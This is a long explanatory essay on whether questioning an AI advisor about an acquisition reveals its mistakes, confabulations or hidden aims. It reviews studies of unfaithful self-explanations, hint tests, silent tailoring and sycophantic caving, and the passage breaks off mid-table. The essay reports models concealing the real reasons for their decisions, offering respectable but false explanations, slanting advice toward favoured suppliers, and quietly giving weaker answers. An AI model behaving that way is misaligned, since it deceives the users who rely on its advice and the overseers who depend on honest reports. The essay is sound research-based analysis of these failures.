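# Whether questioning an AI advisor can expose its errors or hidden aims

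## What questioning an AI advisor is supposed to catch

An AI advisor is a language model that recommends a course of action and can answer questions about its recommendation. Executives now ask such models about strategic matters, including which companies to buy. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support its boardroom work, and that a director at one acquisitive company asks an AI to argue against every deal. People usually guard against bad advice from a model by questioning it, as they would a human advisor. They ask what its reasons are, whether it is sure, and what its claims are based on.

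In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US desk workers who use AI on the job, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the 503 executives, 32.8% said they trust AI more than their own judgment, as did 34.8% of the 1,547 managers, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 workers who manage nobody (Peck, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, 2026). About 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers (Batchelder, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, 2026). Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubt. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

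These are all self-reports. Peck notes that the survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice when a decision has serious consequences. Someone who "usually fact-checks" may also be counting a quick follow-up question as a check. Even so, it is odd that executives report both checking more often than workers do and going ahead more often despite their doubts. How often people check is weak evidence of what they catch, which depends on how the advice was produced and what is wrong with it.

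### How a language model arrives at a recommendation

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. It does not look up a verified answer unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a set of documents, and even then the retrieved text is only added to the rest of its input.

The probabilities come from training, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues divide into two stages in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of language from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the result, for example by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Developers also use training to instil rules of conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its rules in *Claude's Constitution*, where Askell,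 Carlsmith and colleagues state that the document directly shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Neither company promises that training always works as intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

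Often another company, the operator, builds a product on the developer's model and offers it to users. The operator writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally cannot see. Askell and colleagues liken the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency. The worker follows reasonable orders without being given reasons, but the agency's norms come first. An airline, for instance, may instruct the model not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take a remark about fog as a forecast of delays. Under the same rules, an operator may restrict what the model does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. The model should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why.

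OpenAI goes further for its own products, such as ChatGPT, pledging never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages. An executive who gets advice through another company's tool has to rely on that company's restraint and on the model's training. Checking the system prompt oneself is difficult. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that system prompts can change rapidly and that Anthropic publishes its own while other labs keep theirs private.

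### Three faults

An honest mistake is an error with an ordinary cause, such as an outdated source, a slip in arithmetic or a false premise from the user. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The question contained everything needed to answer it, and anyone who checks can find the error.

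A confabulation (most researchers say "hallucination") is a fluent, confident statement that the model has made up, not necessarily with any intent to deceive. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate when it writes freely is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts an even mix of valid and invalid plausible statements into the two groups. Sorting is easy when the statements follow a pattern, as spelling does. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model can't tell a person's birthday from the 364 wrong dates if the right one wasn't in its training data. They also derive a minimum error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining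 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Developers who optimise for such tests reward guessing. Business advice involves many facts as obscure as a stranger's birthday. The renewal date of one contract, or the staff turnover at one regional haulier, probably appears in the training text once or not at all.

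A hidden aim is an undisclosed goal that shapes an AI's advice to a user, whether it came from an operator's instructions or from training. Advice shaped this way can consist entirely of true statements. Developers can build something similar into a product. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it quietly gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. The model's limits on cybersecurity and biology came with a visible notice, but Anthropic described this one as "not visible to the user" and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Critics had learned of the practice from a paragraph in a 319-page safety document, not by questioning the model. Under *Claude's Constitution*,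 the model should never give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best available.

A model can report some of its hidden aims. If a system prompt tells the model to prefer a certain supplier, that instruction is in the text the model is processing, so the model could repeat it when a user asks. Experiments can test whether it does.

In other cases the advice is biased, but the model has no information about the bias. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested leading models on seven common business dilemmas. Whatever the company's circumstances, the models mostly chose standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, supporting workers with technology over replacing them, and the long term over the short. The study covered seven models and 15,000 simulations, and rewording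 the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change the preference, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. Nobody had told the models to promote these strategies. The researchers attribute the preference to training text in which words like "augmentation" sound progressive and "commoditization" sounds stale.

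This kind of bias can benefit particular companies. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) tested seven models on programming tasks and found that they favoured Google and Amazon services without being told to. Some altered users' code to use a preferred provider, which would raise suspicions of a commission if a human consultant did it.

The clearest evidence that a bias can be missing from a model's own account of its decisions comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models pairs of loan applications that differed in a single detail. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sentence about membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. The model's reasoning text, which it writes step by step before answering, cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it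 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. The effect is small, and the researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. They also leave open whether the model is concealing the factor, since someone reading the reasoning text would miss it either way.

A tilt is not strictly an aim, but it belongs with hidden aims because in both cases the advice is slanted and nothing in the conversation reveals this to the client. Questioning might draw out an instruction that the model can repeat, but it is likely to help less when the model can't explain its tilt. Warnings may not help much either. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which studies biased choices between lotteries, argues that models imitate human behaviour even when a disclaimer labels it a bias.

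### An acquisition in two versions

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case in which the chief executive of a retail chain asks an AI advisor whether to buy a regional logistics firm. The advisor recommends the purchase and states the twenty assumptions its recommendation depends on, including fuel prices, drivers' wages, and the cost of merging two computer systems. If each assumption independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty were right would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

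In one version of the case, the advisor assumes that the logistics firm's largest customer will renew its contract, but the customer has already given notice. The assumption is an honest mistake if it came from last year's annual report and a confabulation if it had no source, but the chief executive reads the same sentence in both cases.

In the other version, all twenty assumptions are sound, but the advisor quietly favours a software supplier. Because the logistics firm runs its warehouses on that supplier's software, the advisor ranked it above a rival that would have suited the retailer better. The preference may come from a line in the system prompt, added because the supplier pays the operator, or it may be left over from training. The chief executive can check every assumption on the list and find nothing wrong.

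Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, and the banks that held mortgage securities in 2008 relied on risk models that badly understated how far losses would spread. An analyst could test such a model by changing an assumption, running it again and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The model produced numbers, without arguments for them. Researchers can test a language model too, as the loan experiment shows, but an executive mostly just asks it questions, and it can respond with further arguments for its advice, as consultants found when they challenged GPT-4. A human adviser can also argue back, but she has a reputation to lose and, in many roles, legal duties to her client, whereas the fund-services executive Joanne McEnteggart told Birchall that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law."

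### The questions, and how to score them

The chief executive asks "Why do you recommend this?" to learn which of the twenty assumptions most affected the recommendation, or whether the supplier's software influenced it. The reply is a self-explanation, which is any account a model gives of how it reached an answer. How much it can reveal depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it identifies the factors that actually produced the answer.

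Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information about logistics. At best, the model rechecks its work and corrects its assumption about the contract. But it may just as easily abandon a correct assumption, because models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even when this makes their answers less accurate.

Asking the advisor for its confidence and evidence gives the chief executive something she can check outside the conversation. She can open the annual report it cites or telephone the customer. Checking should expose a confabulated assumption. The supplier version would pass because its evidence is good.

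The remaining question, "Whom does this serve?", is the only one directly about a hidden aim. Asking it assumes that the model can and will report that aim.

Any of these questions needs two scores, the share of faulty recommendations that questioning leads the user to reject or repair and the share of sound recommendations that it leads the user to reject. An executive who rejects every recommendation catches every fault but also loses all the good advice. If the two rates are equal, the questioning has left her no better than chance at telling faulty advice from sound advice.

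Suppose an advisor recommends 100 acquisitions, of which 20 are bad. Questioning the advisor leads the executive to reject 15 of the bad ones (75%) and 24 of the 80 good ones (30%), so most of the 39 she rejects are good. With these numbers, she comes out ahead only if a bad acquisition costs her more than 1.6 times as much as a missed good one.

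## Whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons

When the chief executive asks why she should buy the logistics firm, the advisor has no record of its decision. It writes its answer the same way it wrote the recommendation, by continuing the conversation so far, which now includes the recommendation and her question. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model explaining itself has no separate information about how it arrived at its prediction. The explanation may still be accurate, since a model that gave weight to fuel prices may well write about fuel prices, but the way it writes doesn't guarantee this.

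Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how closely it resembles human reasoning. A reader can judge plausibility, but not faithfulness, from the text alone. Training favours plausibility because developers reward coherent and helpful answers. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A retailer reading an explanation about logistics is more like the layperson than the doctor.

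Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear, simple example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit, which together gave 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add these numbers but not the way the model had added them. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

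The researchers also asked the model for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily compute, and gave it a hint about the answer. Sometimes the model worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to the suggested answer. The researchers' method captured only a fraction of the model's computation and took hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, so it is too incomplete and slow to check an acquisition memo.

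### The hint test

Most researchers infer faithfulness from behaviour instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard and that existing metrics measure different notions of it. A common approach is to change one factor in the prompt, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this into a working definition, in which a faithful explanation mentions the factor if, and only if, it changed the decision. The loan experiment, in which a sentence about religion changed some decisions, used the same logic.

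In the hint test, the added factor is a cue pointing to a particular answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the hint as the cause and searches the reasoning text for any acknowledgment of the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers with such an acknowledgment.

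The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models that never mentioned them in their reasoning (summarised in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering, which could have made the reasoning a more faithful account of how the models reached their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

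Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning text. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

| Hint added to the question | Switched answers with an acknowledgment |
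|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key among the question's data | 69.9% |
| The letter an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are the most like ordinary business conversation. An executive may well mention what the advisor told her last week or what her chairman thinks.

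The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates also depend on the judge. When Young replaced the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

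Users often can't see the reasoning text. With a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models may simply have had little reason to mention the hint, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to explain it.

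### Influences from emails and documents

Multiple-choice questions with a professor's opinion planted in them are very different from questions about strategy. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test on newer models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The models also received material that revealed the user's leanings, such as emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history. This material came in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if the model had searched a mailbox. It either summarised the user's preference or left the model to infer it.

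Across all models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the material arrived. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the emails. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the material came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the tool and user-message conditions ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

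A model silently tailors an answer when the answer follows the preference but the reasoning text doesn't record the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning text records the decision in 60% of those, the model has silently tailored 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of its answers. For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for material from tools.

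Suppose the retailer's advisor can search the chief executive's mailbox, which contains an email in which she told a colleague that she has always wanted a logistics arm. The advisor recommends the purchase, and she takes this as independent support for her idea. The advisor's reasoning text is less likely to reveal the email's influence than if she had typed the same words into the conversation.

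Someone questioning an advisor could tell it to disclose its influences. Gema and colleagues tried a system prompt that told the model to name where it had found anything relevant and to explain what effect this had on its answer. This narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between tool material and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently tailored their answers to user messages more often. The instruction worked as intended on GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models, which silently tailored their answers to tool material less often.

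Giving the transcript to another model helped somewhat in detecting tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna rated how far each answer had been tailored, and it rated a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of this improvement over guessing came from the conversation and the final answer. Adding the reasoning text raised the figure by one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message and had no detectable effect when the cue came through a tool.

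### Asking "why?" afterwards

These experiments examine text that a model writes before it answers, but an executive usually asks for reasons afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which an expected item (here Einstein) appeared more than 99% of the time without interference. They then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's reasoning text, written as if the model had thought of it. One reason was extreme (the model hates humans, and Einstein was one) and the other was plausible (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name). With the extreme reason, the models included the expected item in only 8% to 26% of lists.

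The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models gave the extreme reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies and the plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%, depending on the model. Otherwise they usually gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used a strict definition of disclosure and seem to have asked the question even when the model had kept the item on its list.

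Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and they found that internal patterns associated with sycophancy and deception were active while the models made up their explanations. That suggests concealment, but a model that was only writing the reason people usually give for such a list would produce much the same replies. The more useful result for the chief executive is that all three models disclosed the respectable reason more often than the disreputable one. Favoring a supplier that pays the operator is a disreputable reason for recommending an acquisition, so an advisor may be less likely to disclose it.

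### Evidence that explanations are informative

The best case for self-explanations is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne, Kang and colleagues. They object that hint tests depend on hints swaying models' answers, which they expect to happen less often as models improve. Catching fewer failures for that reason would not show that explanations have improved. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

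In one of their tasks, a model reads an employee's profile, predicts whether she will soon leave the company, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another employee from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as overtime and salary. A second model, the predictor, has to guess what the first model will say about this other employee. It guesses once knowing only the first model's original answer, and once with the explanation as well. The measure is the normalised gain:

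normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the gain in predictors' accuracy from seeing the explanation, divided by the largest gain possible. A score of 1 would mean that predictors were always right with the explanation, 0 that it didn't help, and a negative score that it made them less accurate overall. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. That gain of 9.55 points, out of a possible 27.5, gives a score of 0.347.

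The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, marketing, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and averaged the scores over five predictors. Every model scored above zero, from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%. These results suggest that models' self-explanations are at least partly informative.

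But any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. The advantage is small, though. For the Claude models, the normalised gain was 30.2% with self-explanations and 28.0% with other models' explanations. In every family, other models' explanations achieved at least 88% of the gain from self-explanations. Another capable model that saw the case and the answer could therefore have written most of what a self-explanation conveys.

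Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, so the principle, though plausible, did not determine its choice. Moral dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain of the seven datasets, averaging 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas.

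An explanation can score well on this measure and still omit the one factor the chief executive needs to know about. Suppose an observer tries to predict the advisor's verdict on 100 slightly altered acquisitions and gets 70 right without an explanation. In 10 of the 30 she gets wrong, the verdict depends on whether the target uses the favoured supplier's software. She then reads an explanation that covers debt, drivers' wages and overlapping routes, and it helps her correct 10 of the other 20 errors. The normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%, which is close to the best that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured, but she still gets all 10 supplier cases wrong.

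They acknowledge that their measure covers the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open how the results carry over to models with an incentive to misreport their reasons. The hint test has the opposite weakness, because it checks only whether a model discloses one influence chosen by the researcher and doesn't measure what else the explanation gets right. The two kinds of result are compatible, but the hint test is more relevant to someone worried about a hidden influence.

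### What would change the advisor's mind

An executive might ask what would have to be different for the advisor to recommend against the deal. Researchers call the answer a counterfactual self-explanation. It is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, which anyone can check by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether the person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could get the model's answer for every one and find exactly where it changed. They then asked the model how to change the person's details to reverse a given answer. The suggested changes worked 97.14% of the time on average, but they were often far larger than necessary. In a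 similar task on house prices, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 what would make it judge a house to be worth more than $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it gave the largest house the data allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, the success rate on the income task fell to 36.30%, and most of the proposed changes were too small to reverse it. Across all tasks, the models identified the exact smallest change only 14.9% of the time. An advisor with the same weakness might tell the chief executive that it would oppose the deal if the price doubled, which is true but too large a change to be useful. If asked for the smallest price increase that would change its advice, it might say 8% and then, in a new conversation, recommend the deal at a price 10% higher.

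Larger models did better in a later study. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and short statements to change their own classification of the text. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. The 2025 experiments had found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest models were already fairly large, and they compared each edit with the smallest one possible. Kalyvas and colleagues included models as small as a billion parameters and did not make that comparison.

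They also found that the model's explanations looked better but were less faithful when it identified the key reasons for its classification before making the edit. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages that people consider relevant, but fewer of them changed the classification.

A counterfactual answer is still more useful than a general account of reasons, because the chief executive can test it. She can open a new conversation, change only the price or the supplier's software, and see whether the recommendation changes. Because she is observing the advisor's behavior, the result doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. However, she has to suspect that the supplier matters before she can test for it, and she should repeat the test, since Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model's answers can vary between runs and with trivial changes of wording.

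### Whether models can report their internal states

If models could observe their own processing, better training or better questions might yield faithful explanations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for this ability in Anthropic's models. To qualify, a model's report had to be accurate and depend on the internal state it described. The model also had to detect that state internally, rather than infer it from its earlier output, and register it as a state before putting it into words. Lindsey could test this last condition only indirectly.

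Lindsey tested whether a model could notice a state planted in it. He recorded the internal activity that text in capital letters produces, subtracted the activity for comparable ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. The visible text contained no clue to the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected anything it wrote. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey warns that even then the models may make up details, such as a description of the thought as overly intense.

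Another of his experiments comes closer to asking an advisor why it said something. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intended. The model evidently used its internal state to judge whether it had meant to say the word, and he could make it claim a choice it had never made by changing that state.

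Other researchers have found similarly limited abilities. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters was asked plainly whether someone had injected a concept. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, although better prompting improved detection greatly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that the model's reports tracked the changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), however, calls the overall evidence mixed. It cites an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

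So models can sometimes observe something about their own processing, but the abilities shown so far are narrow. Noticing a single concept that a researcher has planted at a carefully chosen strength is much easier than working out which of twenty assumptions decided a recommendation. Lindsey's best results came from the two most capable models he tested, both since superseded. He expects introspection may improve further, and points out that it might also help a model deceive.

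### What a good explanation is worth

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate, regardless of what it reveals about the model. An argument can be sound even if it played no part in producing the advice, just as carrying the 1 is a sound way to reach 95. If the advisor says that the logistics firm is a good buy because its largest customer will renew, the chief executive can call the customer and learn that it has given notice, even if the advisor made up that reason after she asked.

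The explanation is much weaker evidence about what caused the advice. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a preference for the software supplier influenced the recommendation. Suppose also that an advisor with such a preference would mention it 30% of the time when asked for its reasons, and an advisor without one never would. If the explanation doesn't mention one, the chance of a hidden preference falls only to about 7%. If advisors disclosed the preference 70% of the time, close to the average that Young found in reasoning texts, it would fall to about 3%.

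If the advisor did mention the supplier, by contrast, she would learn a great deal. So the question is worth asking, as long as she doesn't treat an answer that omits the supplier as proof that the advisor is unbiased. Both disclosure rates are also high for a preference that someone wants to keep secret. If an operator has told the advisor not to reveal it, or training has taught it not to, the rate could be close to zero, and a persuasive explanation would barely change her 10% estimate.

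## What a challenge does to right and wrong answers

Suppose the chief executive writes "Are you sure?" or "I don't think that's right" without asking for reasons. The advisor may drop a sound recommendation, correct a faulty one, or keep the faulty one and argue for it harder.

Researchers study the effect of a challenge by using questions whose answers they know. The model answers, the researcher challenges it in the same words whether it was right or wrong, and the model answers again. The cave rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

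Early work focused on whether models abandon their answers when challenged. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues followed models' answers with challenges such as "Are you sure?" The models frequently changed their answers across a range of classification tasks, and accuracy often fell, as Saadat and Nemzer recount in *Certainty robustness* (2026). Laban and colleagues attributed this to sycophancy learned in training. Sharma and colleagues found support for that explanation the same year. Five leading assistants wrongly admitted to mistakes when users objected, and human raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, so training a model on such ratings rewards it for backing down.

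The cave rate alone isn't enough to judge whether challenging a model is a good idea, since a model with a cave rate of zero may never change any answer, including a wrong one.

### The break-even rule

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines the two rates in a simple rule. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. A share 1 − a of the answers is wrong, and the challenge repairs a fraction c of those. It also destroys a fraction k of the right ones. So

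change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when c is greater than a(c + k), which means that a challenge helps only if

a < c / (c + k)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. When a model is right more often to begin with, a challenge puts more right answers at risk and there are fewer errors to correct.

Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions with four options, challenging every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely, and Lee then recorded the letter to which it gave the highest probability. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), initially got 66% of 1,000 exam questions right. With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 770 words, it changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. It therefore lost about 90 of its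 660 right answers and corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong ones, a net gain of 57 answers, or 5.7 percentage points. The break-even accuracy, above which challenges at these rates would lose more right answers than they gained, was 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%, compared with the model's initial 66%.

Random switching can't fully explain the corrections. With four options, a model that dropped every wrong answer and picked at random among the other three would correct a third of its errors. Qwen3-4B corrected more than a third and kept most of its right answers, so it must have been rechecking some of its answers.

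The result reversed when Lee cut replies off after 96 tokens, or around 70 words. Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Its break-even accuracy fell to 59%, below its actual accuracy, so the challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, a loss small enough to be chance. The larger Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points with short replies, which is probably not chance, and gained 3.8 with long ones. Across Lee's four comparisons, longer replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points and changed the cave rate much less.

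An executive who demands a one-line answer to "are you sure?" might also lose these corrections, although Lee cut the replies off rather than asking for short ones.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models probably have, and Lee turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. A model that reasons before answering may depend less on the length of its visible reply. The questions were also multiple-choice, whereas the chief executive's advisor has to write its own answers. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Qwen3-4B adopted the user's wrong answer 4.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 35.6% of the time when it had to write out its own answer.

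### Why other experiments found more harm

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (September 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil asked two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trivia questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed 42% to 43% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. Aamir and Bin Adil advised against asking small models to double-check themselves.

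Researchers predicted that, at every model size, challenges would turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but their own follow-up disproved this. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models with up to 14 billion parameters on a pool of 568 trivia questions. The smallest model, from the Qwen2.5 family, had a cave rate of 17.9% and a correction rate of 3.6%. The largest, also a Qwen2.5 model, had a cave rate of 15.1% and a correction rate of 22.9%.

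Aamir and Bin Adil describe a challenge as roughly neutral for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose cave and correction rates are about equal. That is too generous by Lee's rule, because equal rates put the break-even accuracy at 50%, and a model that is right more often than that loses accuracy when challenged. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a cave rate of 18.3% and a correction rate of 19.4%, and it answered at least 345 of the 568 questions (61%) correctly. At that accuracy, the expected loss is about 3.5 percentage points. The correction rates are also noisy, because they come from only 120 to 224 exchanges per model.

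Aamir and Bin Adil's design explains much of the difference from Lee's results. They told the models to answer concisely and capped replies at 150 tokens. With a similar cap of 96 tokens, Lee's Qwen3-8B had a correction rate of 21.8%, close to theirs. Trivia questions also give a model less to recheck. A model can redo a calculation to find a slip, or rule out an option that doesn't fit, but it can't work out a name it never learned.

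Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that repeating a question corrects few factual errors. He took 81 trivia questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly both when first asked and when re-asked. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. He had selected errors that survived one repetition, but re-asking also corrected very few errors in his wider set. Saying only "I think that's wrong" was no better at producing corrections and did make the model abandon right answers.

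Both kinds of error could occur in the acquisition case. If the advisor had added up the cost of merging the two computer systems incorrectly, "are you sure?" might prompt it to redo the sum. But rechecking will not reveal the largest customer's notice, because the advisor has never seen it.

### Larger models

Saadat and Nemzer tested four much more capable models in early 2026, using 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They challenged each first answer in two separate conversations, once with "Are you sure?" and once with "You are wrong!", and graded the replies by hand without knowing which model had written them. Their counts give these rates:

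| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": caved / corrected | Change in accuracy | "You are wrong!": caved / corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
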